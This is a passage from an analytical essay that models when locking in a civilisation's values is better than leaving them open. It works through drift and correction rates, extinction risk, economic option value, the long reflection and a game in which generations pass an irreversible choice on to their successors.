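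r·(c + p(r + h)) / ((r + h)(r + h + δ + c)).

Lock-in is worth more than this when

p > rc / ((r + h)(h + δ + c)).

With r at 0.01 and h at 0.005, the threshold falls to about 0.19 in the drift-heavy case and 0.44 in the learning-heavy case. A slightly larger h, about 0.006, would make lock-in the better choice in the learning-heavy case at p = 0.4.

Estimates of extinction risk differ by much more than that. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, or about 0.23% a year if the risk is constant. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Tarsney identifies the most pessimistic academic estimate as the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% for the coming century,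 or about 0.69% a year.

| Yearly risk that lock-in removes | Source of the figure | Threshold, drift-heavy | Threshold, learning-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Ng's upper figure | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 0.1% | Stern | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 0.23% | Median at the 2008 conference | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.69% | Rees | 0.16 | 0.37 |

Only Rees's figure changes the verdict in the learning-heavy case, and using it is doubtful because other writers report it as the chance that civilisation will collapse. All four figures are also too high for h, which covers only the risk that lock-in would remove and so excludes risks such as asteroid impacts.

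The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If h is 0.005 for ever and r falls to 0.001, the learning-heavy threshold drops to 0.11, and it approaches zero as r falls further. A permanent yearly risk destroys almost all of a very long future, so removing it is worth almost any moral error. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses the same mathematics in a different setting. If humanity faces a constant 20% risk of extinction each century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century adds just five-ninths of a century's value, while eliminating it for good would have infinite value. Thorstad says he knows of no proposal that could do this, and he doubts that institutions founded today will still be reducing risk in millions of years. But a lock-in that lasted that long would be such an institution, so someone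 who thinks AGI makes permanent lock-in feasible cannot use this doubt to dismiss permanent protection from extinction.

As an alternative, Thorstad considers a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a few centuries and then drops to a very low level. Suppose the open future faces a total extinction risk of 20%, all of it early, and lasts a very long time if it survives. The threshold is then 0.8 times π*, which is 0.27 in the drift-heavy case and 0.64 in the learning-heavy case. Removing the risk still strengthens the case for lock-in, but it no longer outweighs all other considerations.

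Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the value of the future as the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, multiplied by the value of the future given survival. With illustrative figures of 80% and 10%, this gives 0.08. A lock-in could increase that by at most 25%, to 0.10, by making survival certain. It would still do more harm than good if it also reduced the value of the future given survival from 10% to below 8%.

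Lock-in might instead make extinction more likely. A rigid society could fail to respond to a danger that its founders never imagined, and a central authority could make one fatal mistake on everyone's behalf. If lock-in adds a yearly risk h and openness adds none, the threshold becomes

p > c(r + h) / (r(δ + c − h)),

provided that h is smaller than δ + c. If h is larger, lock-in never wins. With r at 0.01 and h at 0.005, the drift-heavy threshold is 0.6. In the learning-heavy case the formula gives 1.5, which no probability can reach. Much smaller risks would be enough to change the verdict. At p = 0.4, an added risk of about 0.14% a year cancels the advantage of lock-in in the drift-heavy case. In the learning-heavy case, 0.17% a year is enough to rule it out even for someone who is certain of her values.

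### If someone else locks in later

Declining to lock in does not stop anyone else from doing it. Suppose that there is a chance λ each year that a later group fixes whatever values the civilisation then holds, and that the locked period is so long that the years before it hardly count. The open future is worth the average of g(t) over the possible dates of that event, which is

π* + (p − π*)·λ / (λ + δ + c).

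This is the earlier formula with λ in place of r. If the future may also end or the chooser discounts it, r + λ takes the place of r. The threshold is still π*, so the prospect of a later lock-in is no reason to lock in first, as long as the later group freezes a fair sample of the values that an open future produces.

MacAskill's view of this century gives a rough estimate of λ. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. If this meant a one-third chance that everything is settled within a hundred years and a two-thirds chance that nothing is, λ would be about 0.4% a year. At that rate, the open future is worth about 0.34 in the drift-heavy case and 0.74 in the learning-heavy case. The all-or-nothing reading is crude, because many partial changes could reduce the variance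 by the same amount. The estimate is also a personal judgement, and it concerns how soon the future will settle, not whether values will improve before then.

Values locked in later may not be representative of the values society holds by then. MacAskill thinks that people who become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic. If the eventual winner imposes values with a 10% chance of being near-optimal, an open future is worth about 0.1 however quickly society has been learning, and locking in now is better whenever p is above 0.1. This is a serious argument for acting first, but every faction can use it. MacAskill observes that a liberal may think it reckless to risk a future fascist regime, while a fascist may think the same about his own regime giving way to liberal democracy.

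λ doesn't have to stay constant either. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 95% chance of success, the government would have a 60% chance of completing ten stages, which would take it past 10,000 years. For permanent control, the chance of failure would have to keep shrinking from one stage to the next. But a group could start this process well before anyone has the technology for a permanent lock-in.

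### What is known about the two rates

Hanson argues that human values are already drifting fast. Over the past century and a half, the world economy has doubled about every twenty years, and youth movements have repeatedly pushed through large cultural changes. He disputes the common assumption that human nature keeps values within safe limits, arguing that culture determines most of what people admire in one another, and gives the Aztecs as an example of how alien human values can be. To support his doubts about deliberation, he observes that nobody can point to the arguments that changed most people's minds and would have persuaded their ancestors too.

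Hanson's point about speed does not affect the threshold, since speed cancels out. His doubt about deliberation matters much more, because it suggests that change is close to blind and that π* is low. But people can respond to good reasons without being able to put them into arguments. Someone who gives up a prejudice after working for years beside the people it concerned has learned something, even if she could not have convinced her grandmother. Hanson's challenge therefore lowers the estimate of c but does not show that c is near zero.

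Persson and Savulescu (2024) give another reason for pessimism in *On the prospects of longtermism*. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill takes comfort from the fact that people sometimes help others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this but reply that it is easier to harm than to benefit, so accidents and the side effects of what people do for themselves and their families are more likely to do harm than good. They also doubt that concern for the distant future will become a lasting value while people remain partial to those close to them. Their argument mostly concerns the effects of actions, so it bears on δ only to the extent that values decay through similar accidents and side effects.

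Some people, by contrast, trust the processes that will shape the future. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes several views that would justify being open to changes in values. A person might want whatever is truly valuable and expect those processes to find it, or she might expect them to resemble an ideal version of her own reflection. Both views amount to assuming that c is large compared with δ. Moorhouse thinks such views are less tenable than they first appear, but not hopeless.

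Historians can measure how often official values change, but they cannot divide the changes between drift (δ) and correction (c) without already knowing which values are right. In the 16th century, Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. A Catholic would count the change as drift, and a Protestant would count it as correction. Someone who thinks the real mistake was religious persecution would say that nothing had been corrected.

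Even when almost everyone agrees on the direction of a change, its estimated rate depends on the starting date. Hammurabi's laws regulated slavery more than 3,500 years before Britain abolished it in most of its empire in 1833. Counting from Hammurabi makes c about 0.0003, while counting from 1787, when British campaigners founded their society against the slave trade, makes it about 0.02. For drift, one might set δ at 1/250, or 0.004, based on MacAskill's view that the liberal values of the American Constitution have survived in modified but recognisable form for 250 years. The threshold for lock-in is then 0.07 with the first estimate of c and 0.84 with the second.

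The estimate of δ is no better. The Constitution is a famous example because it survived, and one of its amendments abolished slavery, which most people would count as a correction. Other values disappeared by force. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. If the losing side in such a conflict is right, nobody may be left to correct the winners, so c depends partly on whether dissenters survive.

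New technology could change both the drift rate δ and the correction rate c. Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, people who live indefinitely or design their successors' preferences could nearly stop correction. The same technologies would reduce drift, which often comes from new generations as well. The threshold depends on which rate falls further. A dictator who never has to hear an opposing argument might keep δ low, but c would probably fall even more.

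Existing models do not supply the missing numbers. Tarsney's 2019 paper considers actions that aim to put the world in a better state and keep it there. The benefit can be cancelled by a negative event that would make things worse whatever anyone had done, or by a positive event that would have brought about the better state anyway. For values, these events are drift and correction, and their combined rate is δ + c. Tarsney regards this rate as the most important quantity in his model and the hardest to estimate, so he calculates results for a wide range of rates.

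One version of the model assumes that civilisation eventually spreads through space. In that version, spending a million dollars on reducing extinction risk does more expected good than spending it on public health only if the cancelling events occur less often than about once every 7,400 years. Tarsney notes in the published paper that the model could also apply to efforts to improve moral values. In the running example, δ + c is around 200 times the extinction-risk limit. At that rate, improving values and then leaving them open would raise the chance of good values two centuries later by less than one percentage point.

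Since nobody knows the rates, a person choosing today has to average over what they might be. Suppose she sets p at 0.4 and r at 0.01 in both cases. Lock-in gains 0.05 in the drift-heavy case and loses 0.29 in the learning-heavy case, so she should lock in only if she is more than 85% sure the world is drift-heavy. At p = 0.6, the gain is 0.2 and the loss is 0.14, so the threshold falls to 42%. This calculation assumes she must decide now. If she could learn which case she is in from a few decades of observation, she would have a further reason to wait.

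## How long is it worth waiting in order to learn?

A person who can learn more before making an irreversible choice has a reason to wait if what she learns might change her mind. Economists call the value of this opportunity "option value", and some of their best-known work on it concerns land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing a wild area and preserving it. A government can develop a preserved area later but cannot restore the wilderness after developing it. Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year.

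Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. The government does not yet know what the area will be worth in the second period, wild or developed, but it will find out when that period begins. If it develops now, it has to accept whatever developed land turns out to be worth. If it preserves now, it can look at both values and take the higher one. On average this gives it

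E[max(wild, developed)],

where E stands for the average over all the possible outcomes. If it had to fix its plans in advance, it could do no better than max(E[wild], E[developed]). The first amount is never smaller than the second, because a government that sees the news can always ignore it. Economists call the difference quasi-option value. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used the second expression anyway.

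### A profitable investment that should wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) contains a simple example, which *Option value* on the Effective Altruism Forum retells. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

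If the firm builds today, it sells one widget for $200, and its later sales, at an average price of $200 a year, are worth $2,000 in today's money. After paying $1,600 for the factory, it has an expected profit of $600. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has an even chance of building and selling $300 of widgets a year. In today's money, those sales would be worth $3,000 and the factory would cost $1,455, so the expected profit is half the difference, or about $773. The firm should therefore wait, even though building today would make money on average. Waiting avoids the outcome in which it builds, the price falls, and it loses $400.

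If the firm waited a year and learned nothing, its profit would fall from $600 to about $545, because it would lose a $200 sale and save only $145 in interest. The news adds about $227 to that $545. Subtracting the $55 cost of delay from $227 leaves a net gain of about $173. The $227 is the quasi-option value, and the $173 is what Dixit and Pindyck mean by option value. The two differ here, although Fisher argues that they are formally equivalent. His proof cancels terms that match only if the firm would put off building even without any news, and here it would not. A positive quasi-option value justifies waiting only if it exceeds the cost of delay. If the price could instead move only to $250 or $150, the firm would build either way, so the news would be worth nothing and waiting would lose the firm $55.

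McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, extend the idea to benefits that change unpredictably. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. They show that it is almost always better to wait until the benefits exceed the costs by some margin than to follow the usual advice and build as soon as they exceed the costs at all. The margin grows with the volatility of the benefits and shrinks as the interest rate rises. With an interest rate of 2%, no expected growth, and benefits whose variance is about half that of the stock market, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Even if the benefits are likely to shrink by 5% a year, they should exceed the cost by 20% before building.

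McDonald and Siegel also consider a firm whose opportunity might suddenly become worthless, for instance because a rival brings out a better product. A yearly chance of this has exactly the same effect on the decision as adding that chance to the interest rate.

### A rule for locking in values

The same reasoning applies to a group that can lock in a civilisation's values at any time. Until then, it spends its time on inquiry, which raises its chance of identifying near-optimal values from p towards a ceiling A. The ceiling is below 1 because even unlimited inquiry might end in error. If inquiry closes the gap to the ceiling at rate c, the chance after t years is A − (A − p)e^(−ct).

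While the group waits, there is a yearly chance δ that control passes to people who will not use what it has learned. For now, assume that the future is then worth 0, as it is after a mistaken lock-in, and that the locked period is so long that the years before it hardly count. A plan to lock in after t years is worth

V(t) = e^(−δt)·(A − (A − p)e^(−ct)).

At the start, another year of inquiry adds about c(A − p) to the chance of getting the values right. It also puts at risk what the group already has, at an expected cost of δp. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The group should therefore lock in at once when

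p ≥ A·c / (c + δ).

If p is lower than this, the group should wait. The same comparison applies in every later year, with the current chance in place of p, so the group should lock in when its chance of being right reaches A·c/(c + δ). That happens when

e^(−ct) = δA / ((A − p)(c + δ)).

Here A is 0.9, another invented figure, and p is still 0.4. In the learning-heavy case, the first year of inquiry raises the chance of being right by about 0.01, while the loss from waiting is only 0.002. The threshold is 0.9 × 0.02/0.025, or 0.72, and the group reaches it after about 51 years. Waiting until then is worth about 0.56, compared with 0.4 for locking in immediately.

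| Years of waiting | Chance that inquiry has identified near-optimal values | Chance that the group is still in control | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 51 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The exact date matters little, since any wait between 25 and 100 years gives at least 0.50. But if the group waits more than about 157 years, it would have done better to lock in at the beginning, even though it knows far more by then.

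In the drift-heavy case, the first year of inquiry would add 0.005 and subtract 0.008. The group should lock in now because p = 0.4 is above the threshold of 0.30. With the same p and ceiling, waiting is worthwhile only if δ is less than 1.25 times c.

These results are less favourable to openness than those of the previous section, where a learning-heavy future that stayed open for ever had good values 80% of the time in the long run. People in that model could recover good values after losing them, whereas in this one losing control is permanent.

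### Progress that people can recognise

The formula assumes that the group chooses a date in advance. If the group could recognize a breakthrough, it could do better by locking in as soon as it made one. For example, its chance of being right might stay at 0.4 until a single discovery raises it to 0.9, with a 2% chance of the discovery arriving each year. Averaged over the possible dates of the discovery, this gives the same learning curve as before.

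In the learning-heavy case, the discovery has an 80% chance of arriving before the group loses control, so waiting for it is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, instead of 0.56. The threshold for waiting at all is unchanged. But there is no longer a best date to stop waiting, because a group that has made no discovery after 51 years is in the same position as at the start and should keep waiting.

Moral inquiry may be different, because a group that becomes convinced of a new theory of value may have no independent way to check it, whereas scientists can often test a result. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists people's bad calibration about their own philosophical competence among the flaws they may need to fix before building extremely powerful technologies. A badly calibrated group cannot apply the waiting rule reliably. If its true chance is 0.4 but it believes that it has reached 0.72, it will lock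 in immediately and give up a plan worth 0.56.

Better methods that speed up inquiry strengthen the case for waiting and shorten the best wait. If inquiry in the learning-heavy case were ten times faster, the best wait would fall to about 16 years and the plan would be worth 0.81. If drift were ten times slower instead, the plan would also be worth 0.81, but the best wait would be about 156 years.

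### Is it always better to keep options open?

Someone who keeps the same values, stays in charge, and gives up nothing to get information cannot lose by waiting, as Fisher's two expressions illustrate. A civilisation that waits for generations may meet none of these conditions, so this reasoning may not support the common advice that a civilisation unsure of its values should keep its options open.

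The people who decide later may have different values, so leaving them the choice is worth only what they will do with it, as judged by the present group. In the drift-heavy case, the group should lock in now because its successors' future is worth 0. If the successors instead had more than a 15% chance of reaching near-optimal values on their own, the group should wait. At a 30% chance, the best wait is about 22 years. In the learning-heavy case, the group should wait unless its successors would on average produce a future worth less than −1.6, which is far worse than extinction.

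The best wait also depends on the value of a mistaken lock-in. If that value is −1 instead of 0, and losing control is still worth 0, the best wait in the drift-heavy case is about 63 years. Locking in at p = 0.4 would then have a negative expected value, so even a group that expects to lose control should wait.

A subtler problem is that the people who most need to learn may be the least able to. If inquiry never leads anyone away from good values, a ceiling of 0.9 means that it would eventually correct five in six cases where present values are mistaken. But a civilisation with badly mistaken values may also have bad habits of inquiry, such as punishing dissent or trusting the wrong experts. If inquiry would correct only one mistaken case in six, the ceiling falls to 0.5. The threshold in the learning-heavy case is then 0.4, so waiting no longer gains anything. Hanson's doubts about deliberation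 are therefore a serious objection even if values drift slowly.

Waiting can also use up time in which good things could have happened. Suppose the future has a 1% yearly chance of ending, as in most of the previous section's examples, and nothing good happens until the group locks in. The 1% then adds to δ, as the chance that an opportunity becomes worthless adds to the interest rate in McDonald and Siegel's model. The best wait in the learning-heavy case falls from 51 years to 13, and its value falls to about 0.42.

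But the group can act on its best current guess each year while it waits, without making that guess permanent. The best wait then goes back to 51 years, however likely the future is to end, because a year spent acting on the current guess is worth as much, on average, as a year spent after locking in the same guess. The only drawback of waiting is then the chance of losing control. So a civilisation that can act on its values provisionally has a much better case for delay than one that cannot act until it is sure.

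The option may also be lost because someone else uses it first. The previous section's rough estimate, based on MacAskill's views, was that the chance of a later lock-in is about 0.4% a year. If any such lock-in would impose worthless values, adding this chance to δ cuts the best wait in the learning-heavy case to about 29 years and its value to 0.48. This makes a long delay harder to defend, but it does not justify locking in at once.

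### When better information favours caution

Expecting to learn a great deal later does not always justify taking more care now. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examined when it does. He compared people who face the same uncertainty today but expect different amounts of information before their next decision. One source counts as more informative than another if everyone who might use it would do at least as well with it as with the other.

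He shows that when a choice is completely irreversible, anyone who would wait for poor information should also wait for better information. Better information can only help someone who has kept her freedom to choose, and it makes no difference to someone who has already committed, because she can't use it. Full lock-in is completely irreversible, so improving the prospects of moral inquiry can never turn a good case for waiting into a case for locking in now.

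The effect of learning is harder to predict when a commitment can be partial. Epstein considers a planner who decides how much farmland to pave over, which can't be undone. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land he should pave now. But Epstein also finds a case in which better information can have the opposite effect. A saver must decide how much to spend before she learns what her later investments will earn. Better information gives her a reason to save more, so that she has more money to invest when the news is good. It also gives her a reason to spend more now, because she will invest more wisely and be better off later.

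Her relative risk aversion, a common measure of curvature, determines which reason is stronger. It is 0 if value grows in proportion to wealth, 0.5 if value grows with the square root of wealth, and 1 if value grows with its logarithm. The prospect of better information makes her save more if her relative risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar dividing line for environmental dangers. In their model, people consume something that may prove harmful later, and the damage depends on total consumption, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos. Scientists will learn more about the danger before people decide how much to consume in the second period. If people expect this progress, they can expect to make better decisions later and worry less about the future,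 so they may consume more now. But their later consumption will also respond more strongly to what scientists learn, which makes their future less predictable and gives them a reason to consume less now.

Which effect is stronger depends on prudence, which is how strongly a person saves in response to risks to her future income. Gollier and colleagues show that expected scientific progress justifies less consumption today only if absolute prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is constant, this requires it to be below 1. In a numerical example with square-root utility, raising the quality of the expected information cut present consumption from 10 units to 4. When people could not remove what they had already released, it fell below 2. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and no such constraint, better information raised consumption.

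Economists disagree about whether people's relative risk aversion is above or below the threshold. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and say it would have to be around 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, later concluded that the economic case for precaution based on option value is weak because of these other effects.

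Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that conditions like Gollier's are sufficient but not necessary for better information to favour caution, so caution may still be right when the conditions fail. The numerical example partly supports this. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and irreversible releases, slightly better information reduced present consumption at one level of information and increased it at another. In simulations that separated dislike of risk from the wish to spread benefits evenly over time, Narain and colleagues also found that only a strong wish for evenness could make better information favour less saving.

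This dispute does not weaken Epstein's result about full lock-in. It matters for decisions of degree, such as how much of a limited resource a civilisation should use before it has settled its values. Expecting to understand much more in a century does not by itself determine the answer. The civilisation might reasonably save more of the resource for then, or use more now because its descendants will spend the rest so well.

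### The long reflection

The best-known proposal to wait is Ord and MacAskill's long reflection, in which humanity would make itself safe and then work out what is valuable before taking any irreversible step. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre in Oxford, which gave the decision to spread to the stars as an example of such a step.

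Supporters disagree widely about how long the reflection should last. Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. If the future could last for trillions of years, a million years is at most a millionth of it, so the time itself is a small loss, and the danger is that something goes wrong during the wait.

In the waiting model, the best wait becomes very long only if inquiry is slow. At the learning-heavy rate of inquiry, each tenfold cut in drift adds only a little over a century to the best wait. Slowing drift and inquiry by the same factor lengthens the best wait by that factor but doesn't change the value of waiting. With the same ratio between the two rates, a million years is the best wait only if inquiry takes about a million years to close most of the gap and the group loses control, on average, only once in about four million years. The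 need for such secure control is why supporters of reflection want humanity to become safe first. If inquiry is any faster than this, the argument for reflection supports a much shorter period.

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) rejected the proposal outright. The most worrying objection is his later warning that an authority able to protect the reflection could also freeze everyone's values.

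The force of this objection depends on which values the authority would lock in. If it locked in people's current best guess, the result would be no worse than if they had deliberately locked in their best guess at the start, and after some inquiry it would probably be better. If it imposed values with only a 10% chance of being near-optimal, the reflection would be much less appealing. But suppose the authority would either do this at once or let the reflection run as planned. In the learning-heavy case, waiting would still be better than locking in immediately as long as the chance of such a takeover was below about 34%. This is a reply to someone who would otherwise lock in her values today, but not to Hanson, who prefers to leave values to competition, which would need no such authority.

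In an online discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant replies that the disagreement is about values. The main purpose of the long reflection is to steer the distant future by present standards, and Hanson has little interest in doing that, which may explain why he is less impressed by its benefits. But people who share that purpose have even more reason to fear an authority that betrays it.

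*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress, a problem that would arise even if the authority were trustworthy. New technologies and ways of living give people evidence about what makes a life go well, and a society that stops producing them may have less to reflect on. If a ban on irreversible steps halved the rates of both drift and inquiry, the best plan in the learning-heavy case would still be worth 0.56, but people would have to wait 102 years for it instead of 51. In the drift-heavy case, the reflection would be worth starting only if it cut drift from 0.02 to below 0.0125 without slowing inquiry.

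## What if each generation can decide or pass the choice on?

The waiting rule assumes that one group with fixed values makes the choice and that its only worry is losing control. But if the choice stays open for centuries, many generations will face it, and each may want something slightly different from what its parents wanted. A generation that waits lets the next one choose, and the next one can also wait.

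The master's thesis on value drift mentioned earlier treats this situation as a game with a fixed number of generations. Each in turn either makes one irreversible decision or passes the choice to the next. If no earlier generation has decided, the last one must. Later generations know more about the world but have different preferences. In the thesis's example, a government could make a large, irreversible investment in a climate technology. Further research might turn up a better one, but climate sceptics are likely to win the next election and would neglect climate protection. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) ask a similar question about when an AI system's imperfectly aligned values are good enough to justify handing it a decision.

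### What it costs to leave the choice to others

In a simplified version of the model, the best decision depends on a feature of the world that shifts up or down by a random amount in each generation. The shifts are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². People can observe past shifts but can't predict future ones. Preferences also move by β per generation, always in the same direction. Whoever decides picks what suits her own preferences best, given what she knows.

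A generation's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it would have wanted with full knowledge. If generation i leaves the decision to generation j, and N is the last generation, its expected loss is

σ²(N − j) + β²(j − i)².

The first term comes from shifts generation j could not foresee. The second comes from the change in preferences between generations i and j, and it quadruples when the delay doubles.

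Waiting d generations therefore brings a gain of σ²d and a loss of β²d². The net gain is greatest when d is σ²/(2β²) and falls to zero when d is σ²/β². With invented values of 4 for σ² and 0.5 for β, a generation would prefer to wait 8 generations, for a gain of 32 and a loss of 16. Waiting 16 generations is no better than deciding now, and waiting longer is worse. With these values, passing the choice to the last generation is worth considering only if no more than 16 generations remain.

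### Why the first generation acts too soon

We can work out what each generation will do by starting from the last and going backwards, assuming that a generation passes the choice on when both options are equally good. A generation with 16 or fewer left after it passes the choice on, knowing that it will be passed on until the last generation. A generation with 17 left would lose 72.25 by passing the choice on and 68 by deciding, so it decides. Generations with 18 to 33 left pass the choice on because they know that the one with 17 left will decide. For a generation with 34 left, the next one willing to decide is 17 generations away, which is too long to wait, so that generation decides itself. The pattern repeats every 17 generations.

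| Generations left | What happens | First generation's loss | Its loss if it could fix the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The last generation decides | 64 | 48 |
| 17 | The first generation decides | 68 | 52 |
| 25 | The eighth successor decides | 84 | 84 |
| 33 | The 16th successor decides | 132 | 116 |
| 34 | The first generation decides | 136 | 120 |

In the last row, the first generation would like its eighth successor to decide, which would reduce its loss from 136 to 120. But that successor would still have 26 generations after it, and it would lose 104 by deciding but only 88.25 by passing the choice on for another nine generations. The first generation can foresee that the successor would pass the choice on, so its real alternative to acting now is a delay of 17 generations. That delay would raise its loss to 140.25, so it acts now.

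The eighth successor would promise to decide on time, because it would lose 104 by keeping the promise but 152 if the first generation decided. Every generation would be better off if the eighth successor decided than if the first did. But once the first generation passes the choice on, it can't take it back, and the eighth successor then gains by breaking its promise. The first generation locks in a decision early because it can't bind its successors to a date, even though it is neither impatient nor hostile to them.

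*The Dynamics of Delegated Decision Making* (Roberts, 2013) describes a similar problem in football, where the player with the ball decides what to do next. If her teammates tend to keep the ball too long, she has a reason to keep it too, and the whole team may regret the result. Roberts shows that this hogging cannot last if the players have common interests. Similarly, in the generational model, everyone passes the choice on until the last generation if β is zero.

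The exact pattern holds only if everyone knows how many generations remain. With 35 left instead of 34, the first generation would pass the choice on and its successor would decide. But the choice is never passed on more than 16 times, however long the future is. With 1,000 left, the 14th successor decides, and nothing that people learn in the following 986 generations can affect the outcome.

### Paying people to wait

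The thesis compares this result with the choice of a social planner who gives every generation's losses equal weight. With 34 generations left, she would leave the decision to the 25th successor. The 17th successor's preferences are in the middle of the range, but what can be learned by waiting another eight generations justifies the delay. The average loss would be 77.5, compared with about 234 if the first generation decides. According to the thesis, an earlier decision may be better if preferences vary widely at first and converge later, because it takes more account of the people whose preferences differ most.

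As a remedy, the thesis suggests subsidising early generations to wait and taxing later ones, which benefit from a decision closer to their own values. In the 34-generation example, the first generation loses only 4.25 more by passing the choice on than by deciding. The 17th successor, which would then decide, gains about 140. If both could convert their losses into money at the same rate, a payment of slightly over 4.25 would persuade the first generation to wait. Further payments could move the decision to the planner's date.

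To receive money from its successors, the early generation would have to borrow and spend more, leaving them to repay the debt. They would have had no say in the bargain and might refuse to pay. Even people who can negotiate directly may fail to agree on a better plan. *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2016) studies groups whose preferences and balance of power change over time. It shows that if the balance of power during the negotiation matches the one in the later decisions in a certain way, the group can agree only on the outcome it would have had anyway.

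### Steady drift and sudden change

A reader of the thesis summary who works on the timing of giving pointed out that the best time to spend depends heavily on the kind of drift. He had been treating drift as a small yearly chance of losing everything, as in the discount-rate calculation. If values instead change slightly every year, he said, it might be best to spend much sooner, because each year's decision-makers, with slightly different values, may postpone the decision again.

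The waiting rule does not have this problem. In the learning-heavy case, a group that plans to lock in its values after 51 years will still want to keep that date 25 years in, provided it is still in control, because its values have not changed. Under steady drift, the people in charge after eight generations no longer want what the first generation wanted, so they postpone the lock-in.

Suppose that preferences usually stay the same but have a 2% chance per generation of changing completely. Any decision after such a change gives the first generation a loss of 100, in addition to the loss from whatever people do not yet know. Over eight generations, the expected loss from this sudden drift is about 15, close to the 16 from steady drift. But with 34 generations left, the two kinds of drift lead to opposite choices. Under sudden drift, each generation of waiting adds at most 2 to the expected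 loss and removes 4, so every generation passes the choice on until the last one decides. The first generation's expected loss is then about 50 instead of 136.

Part of this difference arises because the loss from steady drift grows faster as the distance increases, reaching 289 after 34 generations, whereas a complete change can happen only once. But if that faster growth were the only reason, the first generation would still want to wait eight generations. It acts immediately because it expects its successors to put the decision off for too long.

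The comparison between steady drift and sudden change also depends on which average is the same in both cases. If it is the average movement, sudden change is the more urgent danger. Under steady drift, preferences move 0.5 units per generation. A 5% chance of a ten-unit jump gives the same average movement, but the squared loss from a jump is 100, so waiting one generation adds 5 to the expected loss and removes only 4. The second-to-last generation would therefore decide instead of waiting, and so would every generation before it.

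The squared loss also makes an intermediate date attractive. Suppose instead that the loss from drift grew in proportion to the delay. If each generation of waiting added 3 to that loss but brought a gain of 4, every generation would pass the choice on. If it added 5, the first generation would decide at once. The thesis reports the same all-or-nothing result for linear utility.

### Who decides when preferences vary at random

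Preferences may also fluctuate without moving in any particular direction. In one version of the thesis's model, all generations have the same preferences on average, but political upheaval or moral progress gives each one a random shock. A generation passes the choice on if and only if its shock is below some threshold.

For example, suppose the shocks are normally distributed with variance 1 and σ² is still 4. The second-to-last generation loses 4 if it decides. If its preferences differ from the average by x, it expects to lose x² + 1 by passing the choice on, where the 1 comes from its successor's shock. It therefore decides only if x is more than about 1.73 in either direction, which has about an 8% chance of happening. The generation before it has more to gain from waiting, so its threshold is about 2.52 and its chance of deciding is only about 1%.

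Most choices in this example reach the last generation. In a simulation in the thesis, by contrast, early decisions were the most common, and longer delays were less likely. The pattern depends on how much the shocks vary, how long they persist and how fast knowledge accumulates.

In both cases, the people who decide early are unrepresentative. *Delegating Irreversible Policy Decisions with Preference Heterogeneity*, a talk abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events site, studies a closely related game. Policy-makers act if their preferences are extreme enough, and the threshold for acting becomes less extreme as the game goes on. Policy-makers are also more inclined to act than would be best for society.

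Penalising anyone who acts early can backfire, according to the talk's abstract. Extreme policy-makers have the most to gain from acting, so penalties influence them least. In the example above, a penalty of 2 would raise the second-to-last generation's threshold to about 2.24 and cut its chance of deciding from 8% to under 3%. But the generations that still decided would differ from the average by 2.6 units instead of 2.1. When the penalty deters a moderate generation, it also leaves the choice open for an extreme one later.

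If this reasoning applies to value lock-in, the first group willing to act is likely to hold unusual values, even if it has estimated its chances correctly. Its willingness to act is therefore a reason for everyone else to be wary of it.

### Governments that expect to lose power

Alesina and Tabellini (1990) study similar behaviour in governments in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt*. In their model, politicians with different preferences alternate in office. Each uses government debt to influence what the next one does, since a government that inherits large debts has less to spend on its own priorities.

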